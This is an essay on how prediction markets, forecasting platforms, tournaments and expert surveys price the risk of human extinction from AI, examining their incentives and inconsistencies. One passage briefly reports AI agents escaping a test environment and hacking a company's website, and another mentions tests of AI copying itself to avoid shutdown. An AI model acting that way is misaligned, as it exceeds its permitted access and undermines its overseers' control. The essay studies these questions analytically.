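A referee can also distort a price by paying neither Yes nor No. Kalshi took $54 million in bets on when Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, would lose power. Air strikes killed him on 28 February 2026. Kalshi doesn't pay out on deaths, so it called off the contract, which infuriated traders who had expected to win. The Nation reports that Kalshi refunded the bets, but The Block reports that it settled them at the last traded price.

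Under either method, a sensible trader should have ignored Khamenei's death when deciding what to pay. Suppose there was a 25% chance that he would die in office before the deadline, a 5% chance that he would lose power some other way, and a 70% chance that he would stay. A buyer who gets a refund after a death cares only about the other two cases, and the fair price is 5 / 75, or 6.7%. Someone who read that as the chance of a change of leader would be too low by a factor of more than four. (A settlement at the last traded price gives the same answer if the price hasn't moved by then. If it jumps on rumours of an attack, people who bought earlier make a profit.)

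Cancellation rules matter for any contract on a catastrophe, because the catastrophe itself may cause the cancellation. If a platform promised to refund everyone after a nuclear war, the contract's price would not include the risk of nuclear war.

### Which catastrophes the law allows traders to price

American law largely determines which disasters have a real-money price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, may prohibit contracts involving war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest, according to the statute quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. In 2011 the CFTC wrote a rule that banned these categories outright without defining them, and nearly every attempt to apply it led to a dispute, according to the law firm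 Cahill.

The CFTC approved a replacement rule on 4 December 2026. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that it takes effect 60 days after publication. The rule will limit contracts on war, terrorism and assassination, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). BTC-ECHO's *Wetten auf Krieg und Terror* notes that the agency will review contracts individually rather than ban them all, though the CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), called contracts on these three subjects "highly likely" to be against the public interest.

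The proposal also covers contracts that never mention war. If a war could make a contract settle as Yes, the CFTC would treat it as a contract on war unless its terms exclude war as a cause. For instance, a contract on Nicolás Maduro leaving office would count as involving assassination unless it listed only permitted causes, such as election defeat, resignation or natural death.

By that test, Polymarket's detonation contract and a contract on human extinction from any cause would both be contracts on war, since a nuclear war could settle either one. An exchange could try to limit the detonation contract to nuclear tests, but its price would then leave out the attacks people fear. A contract on extinction by AI would have to exclude AI-guided wars, terrorism with AI-designed viruses, and probably any killing that broke a law, so it's hard to say what it would still cover.

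Contracts on natural disasters such as meteor strikes face fewer obstacles because the events they cover aren't crimes. Contracts that settle on an official act or a published number also face fewer. The CFTC's example is a contract on oil closing above $120 a barrel, which wouldn't involve war even though a war could cause it. A pandemic contract that settles on a declaration by the World Health Organization would presumably pass for the same reason. Traders can therefore bet real money on asteroids, eruptions and some side effects of a war, but most of the man-made dangers that people consider likelier to end humanity have no direct price on a regulated American exchange.

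The CFTC objects to war contracts partly because they reward violence and partly because their prices mislead. Governments keep the relevant information secret, and the people who know it can't legally trade on it. Someone planning an attack could buy No shares to make the target look safe. These are good reasons to distrust a low price on a terrorist attack. They apply less well to AI, where much of the evidence is public, though employees of AI companies also know things they can't disclose or trade on.

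The agency accepts that a ban can push trading to foreign sites with less supervision, and it counts this risk in a contract's favour during review. Most trading on extinction has ended up on Manifold.

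## Do the prices on AI extinction behave like forecasts?

Manifold has a good record on ordinary questions. In March 2025 it reported that its forecasts were within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. Nobody can repeat that check on extinction questions, and even if the average error were the same, 4 points would be most of a 5% price.

Some checks on these prices don't require knowing whether extinction happens. Probabilities have to agree with one another, the probability of an event by a deadline should shrink as the deadline approaches, and forecasts should change when people learn something important. Prices that pass these checks can still be wrong, because someone who puts extinction at 0.01% a year can be as consistent as someone who puts it at 10%. Failing a check is more informative, because two prices that contradict each other can't both be right, whatever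 the true probability is.

### Extinction by AI priced above extinction by anything

Extinction from any cause includes extinction by AI, so it must be at least as likely to happen before 2030. Yet Jack, the user who created Manifold's question on extinction from any cause, remarked in its comments that it was trading below the AI question.

The comments are undated, but one user refers to 2030 as seven years away, which suggests they were written in 2023. Users also discuss a figure of 14%, apparently the question's price at the time. A Manifold staff member, commenting under *Manifold predicted the AI extinction statement*, put the AI question at about 25% in mid-2023. If both figures come from the same period, the prices were about 11 points apart, so at least one was off by 5.5 points or more.

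Jack wasn't surprised by the contradiction and blamed it partly on the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a detailed story more likely than the general claim that includes it. When asked about AI, people picture a particular way for the world to end, but when asked about extinction in general, they think about how hard it would be to kill everyone. One commenter reasoned this way, doubting that even a nuclear winter would kill everyone and asking how AI would do it.

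In most markets a contradiction like this wouldn't last, because traders can profit from it without an opinion about the event. Suppose the AI question is at 5% and the any-cause question is at 3%. A trader buys a No share in the first for 0.95 mana and a Yes share in the second for 0.03, spending 0.98. If humanity survives, the No share pays 1. If AI kills everyone, the Yes share pays 1, and if something else does, both pay. The trader gets at least 1 mana for 0.98 whatever happens, and these trades push the two prices together.

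A Yes share on extinction from any cause pays out only when nobody is left to collect. If humanity survives, buying that share together with a No share on AI extinction returns 2% by 2030, but the No share alone would return 5.3%. Traders who want mana they can use will therefore buy only the No share, which leaves the any-cause price too low. They could still remove the contradiction between the two prices by pushing the AI price down, if they were willing to lock up their mana for years.

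Jack's defence of the 14% figure shows how loosely such prices are tied to any calculation. Jack multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, starting with a 50% chance of a weak form of human-level AI by the beginning of 2027 and ending with a 40% chance of extinction if the population falls by 95%. The product was 3.6%, but Jack thought the real risk was much higher because the steps are correlated, and didn't estimate by how much. The correlation could matter a lot, but without an estimate of its effect, someone could use it to defend almost any price from 4% upwards.

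A much smaller market comes close to contradicting itself. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* asks how likely AI is to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, given various earlier events. In May 2026 its prices included these:

| Earlier event | If it happens | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
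| Someone shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |

The overall probability is a weighted average of the two prices in each row, so it must lie between them. It is at most 13% according to the first row and at least 13% according to the second. It can be exactly 13% only if revenue is certain to keep doubling and nobody will shut down an AI for seeking power before 2050. Only two people had traded, so we can infer little from this about larger markets.

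### The version with refunds

On 20 September 2024, Manifold showed two questions on AI wiping out humanity by 2030 among those related to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The ordinary one was at 7%. The other was at 12% and had a note in its title that it would resolve as N/A in 2027, meaning that Manifold would cancel the question and refund all stakes.

The refund was presumably meant to help people who buy Yes. If humanity survives, they get their stake back instead of losing it, while No buyers get theirs back without the profit of about 7.5% they would otherwise have earned.

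This leaves no financial reason for the price to be 12%, or anything else. As with the refunds after Khamenei's death, a trader should ignore the cases in which the contract is cancelled. The only other case is that AI kills everyone before the cancellation, and then Yes wins. A trader who could somehow spend mana after extinction should therefore buy Yes at any price below 100%. A trader who can't is indifferent, because every future in which they are alive ends in a refund. (Reselling at a higher price may not help, if the cancellation also reverses profits from earlier trades.)

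Paying only the No side does help explain the five-point gap, but it may not explain all of it, and 12% may not be traders' honest opinion. A No buyer in the refund version had to lock up 88 mana for every 12 on the Yes side and would earn nothing for it, which makes it easier for a few worried users to keep the price high. The two questions may also have attracted different traders. Since both are about the same event and nearly the same deadline, at least one price was off by about 2.5 points or more, but we can't tell which.

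### From 7% to 5% in 21 months

Comparing prices from different dates requires a common scale. The annual hazard is the chance per year of an event, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the price is p and there are T years left, a constant hazard of

1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

would produce that price. On 20 September 2024 the AI question was at 7% with 5.28 years to go, which gives 1 − 0.93^(1/5.28), or 1.4%. In Accrue's copy from 13 June 2026 it was at 5% with 3.55 years to go, and 1 − 0.95^(1/3.55) is also 1.4%.

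The match is partly luck, because Manifold rounds the displayed price. A price shown as 7% could be anything from 6.5% to 7.5%, and one shown as 5% anything from 4.5% to 5.5%, so the hazard could have fallen by about an eighth between the two dates or risen by a quarter.

| Date | Price | Annual hazard | Range allowed by rounding | Annual return on No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2023 | 25% | 4.3% | 4.2–4.4% | 4.5% |
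| September 2024 | 7% | 1.4% | 1.3–1.5% | 1.4% |
| June 2026 | 5% | 1.4% | 1.3–1.6% | 1.5% |

The last two rows may reflect a steady belief among traders about the danger, with the price falling as the deadline approaches. Someone who put the risk at 7% in September 2024, spread evenly over the remaining time, would have assigned 2.3 of those 7 percentage points to the next 21 months. Once humanity had survived those months, the same belief would give a risk of 4.8%, which Manifold displays as 5%. By this test, the price behaved as a forecast should.

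The other reading is that the missing payoff and the long wait gave traders little reason to move the price. The LessWrong user Scrooge McDuck makes this argument about such markets in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*. Some people did trade, though. If the price had stayed at 7%, No would have been returning 2.1% a year by June 2026, but sellers of Yes or buyers of No evidently pushed it down before then.

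But a small group of patient sceptics would have been enough to produce these prices. The last column of the table is almost identical to the hazard column because both compare the cost of a No share with the 1 mana it pays if humanity survives. Suppose the people buying No think extinction is impossible and will accept a return of 1.4% a year. They would push the price from 7% to 5% on the same schedule as traders who believe in a constant hazard of 1.4%. The two prices can't distinguish between these explanations, and more prices along the same curve wouldn't help.

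The mid-2023 price is harder to reconcile with a steady belief. A constant hazard of 4.3% would have lowered the price from 25% to about 21% by September 2024, but it fell to 7%. Traders may have become less worried as the shock of the first powerful chatbots wore off. However, the staff member who reported the 25% price was concerned about how many Yes shares one user, Catnee, held. If those holdings were keeping the price up, it could have fallen this far without many people changing their minds.

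The question with a 2100 deadline gives another check on timing. Accrue priced it at 14% in June 2026, which is higher than the 5% for 2030, as it should be. But if the hazard stayed at 1.4% a year, the 2100 price would have to be about 65%. A price of 14% implies a 9.5% chance of extinction by AI in the seventy years after 2030, if humanity survives until then. That is about 0.14% a year, a tenth of the hazard before 2030.

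The prices fit a gradual decline in danger as well as a sudden drop on New Year's Day 2030, which would be strange. In the gradual version, the hazard starts at about 1.8% a year in June 2026 and falls by 11% each year. Someone could reasonably believe this if they thought the greatest danger would come when AI first overtakes people, and that humanity would be fairly safe afterwards. By the same pattern, the price for 2030 should have been about 8% in September 2024. It was 7%, but the difference is too small to mean much. So the prices for the two deadlines are compatible. However, if they weren't, hardly anyone would have a reason to correct the 2100 price, because betting on No earns so little.

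### What should have moved the price

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in a post that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Forlini (2026) reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that the post had over 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade.

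The 5% price dates from June, so it can't show how traders reacted to the announcement. The announcement was also a less useful test than its publicity suggests, because it is unclear whether a good forecaster should have reacted at all. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05% a year, or 3.4% between Coxon's post and the start of 2030. A trader who took exactly 10% from Hubinger and spread it this way would have found Yes slightly too expensive at 5%. Manifold's 1.4% a year would add up to about 13% over a decade.

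Hubinger said "more than" 10%, and the risk may not be spread evenly over time. If most of it came before 2030, the price should have risen. But The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he considered the risk from current models low, which suggests he expected more of the danger to come later.

Coxon's post also contained little new evidence. Forlini complained that it gave no specific examples of dangerous projects or reckless decisions, and Harford pointed out that insiders had voiced such fears before, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton when he left Google in 2023. A jump in the price could have meant that traders had learned something from two insiders' willingness to speak, or just as easily that frightened newcomers were buying Yes. An unchanged price could have meant that well-informed traders already knew about such fears, or that traders weren't paying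 attention.

Another event that summer would make a better test. OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed testing environment and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was evidence about what AI systems actually do, so it should have raised the price unless traders had already expected such incidents or thought they had little bearing on extinction.

Major model releases offer a longer but cruder test. Between the September 2024 and June 2026 prices, OpenAI released GPT-5 and AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the hazard implied by the price barely changed. Prices 21 months apart can't show whether it jumped after a release and then fell back, but none of this progress had a clear lasting effect.

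Traders may have expected rapid progress. The bet named in the title of Manifold's 2024 page was offered by two people who expected AI to advance more slowly than others did. They would win if no more than one of seven milestones, including a gold medal at the Olympiad, was reached before 2030. In September 2024, traders gave them a 1.9% chance. People so confident about AI's progress understandably didn't raise their estimate of extinction when some of that progress arrived. Still, the gold medal came more than four years before the bet's deadline, and faster progress should bring some of the danger forward. The flat hazard is therefore mild evidence that the price responds weakly to news.

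### The market that leaked the extinction statement

Manifold's traders respond to information when they can collect their winnings. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, was collecting signatures from prominent researchers and the heads of AI companies for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It wanted to keep the statement secret until its press release was ready.

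On 20 May a user called Quinesweeper created three questions on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. *Manifold predicted the AI extinction statement*, which a Manifold staff member wrote after interviewing several of the traders, recounts the history of the May question. That question opened at 50%, and traders who knew of no such statement quickly pushed it down to 10%. A user called Firstuserhere kept buying Yes. Liquidity was so low at first that bets of around 300 mana, worth about $3, caused visible spikes.

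Three days later another user, Hyperion, saw the statement, the list of signatories and the release date, and told two other traders. All three bet heavily on Yes. The Center for AI Safety asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. Quinesweeper sold their own Yes shares and asked Manifold whether it could delete it, but Manifold replied that it didn't delete markets to protect secrets. Attempts to make the question less visible only drew more attention to it.

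The price settled around 50%, although several people by then knew that the statement was coming. Some of them had agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep buying cheap shares without revealing what they knew. Others filled the comments with jokes, which convinced some users that people were buying Yes for fun. Jack, whom the account describes as Manifold's top trader and who presumably also created the any-cause extinction question, was 95% sure that insiders were trading. But Jack thought the date was uncertain, put the chance of a release in May at 55%, and lost a lot of mana by buying No.

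The researcher Katja Grace had signed the statement and heard a rumour about when it would be released. On the morning of 30 May, she kept refreshing the web page where it would appear. As soon as it did, she bought Yes, raising the price from 59% to 92%. The Center for AI Safety announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

The market gave outsiders a strong hint more than a week early, but its price was far too low until the last half hour. The traders were competing for mana, the same play money they use to bet on extinction. Mana was enough to make people share secrets, organize a cover-up and stay up waiting for a web page, so the use of play money can't be the main reason to distrust the extinction price.

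The comparison is slightly unfair, because some people knew that the statement existed, while nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone before 2030. Still, employees of AI companies sometimes know about alarming test results before the public does. Hyperion and the others could expect their winnings within days, but an employee who buys Yes on extinction because of a secret test result can profit only by selling the shares before the deadline.

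The statement's publication was news about extinction risk because it put the heads of the leading AI companies on record as saying the danger was real. In the discussion that followed, the Manifold staff member called the price of the extinction question "fairly stable at 25%".

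## What forecasting platforms and tournaments say about the same events

A sceptic who wants to lower a 5% price on Manifold has to tie up mana until 2030. On Metaculus, the same person can just enter a lower number, so forecasts don't depend on how much people can stake or how long they are willing to wait. Metaculus does have a lower figure for extinction by AI, as we would expect if those two constraints account for most of Manifold's 5%. But Metaculus has its own version of the payoff problem, which could also lower its figures.

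### Scores that only survivors see

Metaculus grades each forecast by the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what then happened. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, this rule is "proper", which means that people get the best score on average by answering with what they believe. One version, the Baseline score, rescales the logarithm so that an answer of 50% earns 0 and a perfect answer earns 100. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of p earns

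100 × (1 + log₂(1 − p))

and if it does happen, p takes the place of 1 − p. A forecast of zero that turned out wrong would score minus infinity, so the site accepts only answers between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance that humanity goes extinct before the deadline:

| Answer | Score if humanity survives | Score if it doesn't | Average, given a belief of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
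| 20% | +68 | −132 | +28 |
| 5% | +93 | −332 | +8 |
| 0.1% | +100 | −897 | −99 |

The honest forecast is clearly the best when both outcomes count. But if humanity goes extinct, no forecaster will be alive to lose 897 points. A forecaster who cares only about the scores that survivors see can therefore ignore that outcome and score best by giving the lowest probability the site allows, which would be zero if the site set no limit.

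The forecasters most worried about extinction have the strongest incentive to understate the risk. Metaculus's Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Suppose everyone else puts the chance of extinction at 2% and humanity survives. A forecaster who also believes 2% would gain about 2 points by answering 0.1% instead. One who believes 20% and says so would score about -20, and could avoid that loss by answering 2%.

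Metaculus tells its users to predict what they believe, and they have little to gain by doing otherwise. Metaculus explained when introducing its main leaderboard that it adds up Baseline scores across many questions, so users build their reputations mostly on questions unrelated to extinction. If a question closes in 2100, most of today's users will be dead before it is scored, even if humanity survives. This argument is weaker for questions that close within ten years.

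### Medians of 1% and 2%

Metaculus has several questions on extinction, some about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can. In late October 2025, 142 forecasters gave a 2% probability on *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, by will_aldred (2024). Seventy-six forecasters gave the same probability on *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?*, by lbiii (2024).

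Both figures are medians that give recent forecasts more weight, and they don't show how widely forecasters disagreed. In October 2024, the first question had 70 forecasters, with a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2% on Metaculus. Half of the forecasters must have been at about 1% or below, so the other half averaged at least 25%. In January 2025, the second question had 44 forecasters, with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. Some of the highest answers may have been jokes, but many forecasters were evidently not trying to maximize a score they would see only if they survived.

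This makes it hard to compare Metaculus with a market. If those 70 forecasters had bet against one another with equal wealth, the price in the logarithmic model from the first section would have been their average belief, about 13%, even though the typical forecaster gave a probability of 1%. Manifold's price could therefore be higher than Metaculus's forecast even if its traders held much the same beliefs as Metaculus's forecasters.

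Metaculus's other questions allow a rough comparison with Manifold's 2030 deadline. Metaculus (2022) put the median date of the last human's death at February 2046 if AI causes extinction before 2300, with the middle half of the forecast running from May 2033 to 2086. That places a quarter of the pre-2300 risk before May 2033 and at least three quarters before 2100. If the risk by 2100 is 2%, the risk by May 2033 is at most about 0.7%, and the risk by the start of 2030 is lower.

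Such calculations assume that the answers fit together, and they don't fit very well. These were the figures in October 2025:

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | 1% | about 1,800 |
| AI brings the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% | 76 |
| The population falls by 10% or more within five years, by 2100 | 33% | 413 |
| If there is a global catastrophe, AI is the cause | 27% | 433 |
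| If there is an AI catastrophe, the population falls by 95% or more | 25% | 299 |
| If the population falls below 400 million by 2100, extinction follows within 20 years | 22% | 44 |

The first figure, from *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* by jzima (2017), is lower than the second, although it covers every cause. Manifold's traders made a similar mistake, but this case is less clear-cut because a catastrophe that left a few thousand survivors would count for the second question and not for the first. Rounding could also explain the gap, since 1.4% and 1.6% would appear as 1% and 2%.

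Multiplying the next three figures gives a 2.2% chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 95% of humanity. To reach the 2% forecast for a population under 5,000, about nine in ten of those catastrophes would have to kill nearly all the survivors. Forecasters gave only a 22% chance of extinction after a collapse of that size. AI might be more likely than a war or a virus to kill the survivors, which could explain the difference, but the forecasts also moved in opposite directions. Between December 2024 and October 2025, the chance of a 95% fall given an AI catastrophe dropped from 45% to 25% in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), while the forecast for a population under 5,000 rose from 1% to 2%.

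An older comparison, in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, found a wider gap. Metaculus then put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.3%, while its linked questions implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. A version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records implied 3.66%. The extinction and population-loss forecasts could both be right only if people nearly always recover from losing 95% of the population.

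When Metaculus forecasts on two questions contradict each other, users can't profit by trading one against the other. They can only change their own answers, and different people answer each question.

Metaculus users also expect bad outcomes other than extinction. On a question from 2020, 451 forecasters gave a 50% chance that the arrival of AI far smarter than people will go well.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

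In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, gave people much more time and reason to think about these risks. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October of that year with 169 participants. According to its account on the EA Forum, 80 were superforecasters, selected for accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other subjects. (Its tables of AI forecasts list 88 superforecasters.)

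*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own and then discussed them, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. The organizers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who argued again and revised their forecasts. Participants could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

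Extinction here means a population under 5,000, and a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years. The table gives the median forecasts for AI, with about 30 AI experts answering:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
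| Catastrophe, experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For extinction from any cause by 2100, the medians were 1% and 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Dividing their extinction forecasts for 2100 by their catastrophe forecasts suggests that superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to bring the population below 5,000, and experts expected 25%. Many participants argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places that an AI would have little reason to attack. Others answered that an AI could use engineered viruses, nuclear weapons or technology not yet invented.

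The superforecasters' figure for 2030 is one in a million, and Manifold's price in June 2026 was 50,000 times as high. Manifold's prices also place the risk earlier. They imply about ten times as much risk per year before 2030 as after it, while the experts' forecasts imply about twenty times as much risk per year between 2030 and 2050 as before 2030. The experts finished forecasting on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, when powerful AI seemed further away.

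People probably can't tell a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between 3% and 6% of the tournament's extinction forecasts were exactly zero, most of them from superforecasters. The highest of the usual averages of the forecasts was 12 to 179 times the lowest, depending on the risk.

The format of the question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the organizers found that people gave answers about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of a percentage. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had views on the subject. Manifold and Metaculus display percentages, which could well raise their users' answers.

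The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading threat. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts willing to spend months debating existential risks with strangers were unusually open to strange ideas.

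### Paying people to predict one another

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) set out in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The basic version divides skilled forecasters into two independent teams and pays each person more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. Forecasters can collect their prizes while they are still alive, which avoids the payoff problem. Some market designs rely on the same idea.

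Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other might all settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three agree. Each could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. If all three choose the same number, none of them gains by changing it alone, so even zero is a stable outcome.

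Now suppose Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group always does the serious work. They can win only by matching that person, so they have to do the work too. This incentive also depends on everyone believing that careful people will arrive at the same answer.

That assumption is implausible for extinction by AI. After four months of discussion, the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters'. If careful people disagree that much, a forecaster earns the prize by predicting the other group's answers, sensible or not. Someone who thinks the other group is too complacent does best by predicting complacent answers.

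Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with known answers. Among randomly assigned participants, those who had to predict other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those whose rewards depended on the outcome. Both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people work harder, but it can't show that their answers would be right if the whole group shared a mistake.

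Participants in the tournament gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say. The prize depended on their predictions about those two groups, so nothing directly rewarded an accurate forecast of extinction by 2100. The organizers presumably planned to score the forecasts for 2030 against events, which restores the incentive to answer zero.

People who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. In the best fifth, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among 5 experts. The organizers were cautious about treating this as a reason to trust the lower figures, because superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom knew one another's thinking from earlier discussions. The two groups were about equally good at predicting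 experts.

A simpler explanation may be that people tend to assume others think as they do, so anyone whose own view is close to the median will look good at guessing it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried other people were.

They also found that these believers made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if the believers expected the danger to begin only once AI surpasses humans. The suggestion also applies to sceptics, since their forecasts for 2100 won't be tested soon either.

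### Sceptics and believers after eight weeks

Few people changed their minds during the tournament. Participants later complained about slow, anonymous comment threads and too many questions, so a smaller group with one subject might have done better. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, 9 of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. The two groups read, wrote and held video calls over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

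The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they heard. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

The participants also looked for events by 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. A strong candidate was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics wanted demonstrations like this because they gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps.

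The sceptics gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the worried group gave it 88%. Their views of the next thousand years were also fairly similar. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450.

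Disagreement of this kind makes a market price hard to interpret. In the logarithmic model, if the worried group held a quarter of the money and the sceptics held the rest, the price would be about 5%. Someone at the worried group's median would think that too low by a factor of 4, and someone at the sceptics' median would think it too high by a factor of 40.

### Whether a good record should count

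By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more:

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
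| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions on long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Neither group was cautious about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

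The four AI results aren't independent, because anyone who expected language models to improve quickly would have done well on all of them. Treated as a single event, they favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent. A ratio of 3 to 1 is still a decent reason to prefer the experts' views on how fast AI will improve.

It is a much weaker reason to prefer them on extinction. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. A test using only the AI questions might have given a different result. One reader commented on the tournament's announcement that several top performers in another forecasting contest gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster, but there were only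 a handful of them.

Short-range questions also reward assuming that nothing will change, a habit that is useless for spotting a first catastrophe. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that made this assumption, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A person can build an excellent record by doubting dramatic claims and still have that record the day before one comes true. Scoring also does little to separate small probabilities. On Metaculus, someone who answers 1% for an event that doesn't happen finishes less than one Peer point behind someone who answers 0.1%.

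*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extending track records to distant questions as an open problem. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, but few of them concern what a highly capable AI would do to people. Forecasters who predict test scores better can be trusted more on when such an AI will arrive, but not much more on whether it would kill everyone, which is what the sceptics and the worried group disagreed about most.

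The experts' median forecast for 2030, Manifold's deadline, was 0.02%, far below the market price of 5%. Even if AI is now moving so much faster than they expected that all the risk they saw by 2050 will arrive by 2030, their forecast would be 1.1%, less than a quarter of that price.

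## What surveyed experts say, and how all the estimates compare

Defenders of Manifold's 5% price on AI extinction often point out that AI researchers give the same number in surveys. That number comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has asked thousands of researchers how AI will turn out for humanity. Survey respondents don't have to lock up any money, and they get the same payment whatever they answer. But that means they aren't rewarded for accuracy. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change their answers a lot.

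### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who bet on the extinction statement in 2023, has led a survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. The newest published edition is from October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals.

For the main question, respondents assumed that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median probability for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% and the mean was 9%. About one respondent in ten gave it 25% or more.

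Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions, assigned at random. The questions cover human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so they include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

| Question in 2023 | Median | Mean | Respondents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely bad outcome, if such machines exist | 5% | 9% | 2,704 |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
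| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Experts gave higher answers to the question about losing control than to the general one about AI advances, although losing control is only one way AI advances could end humanity. The groups of respondents are large enough that chance probably doesn't explain the difference, which also appeared in the 2022 survey. Manifold's traders made the same kind of mistake when they priced extinction by AI above extinction by anything.

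Adding a 100-year deadline hardly changed the answers. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

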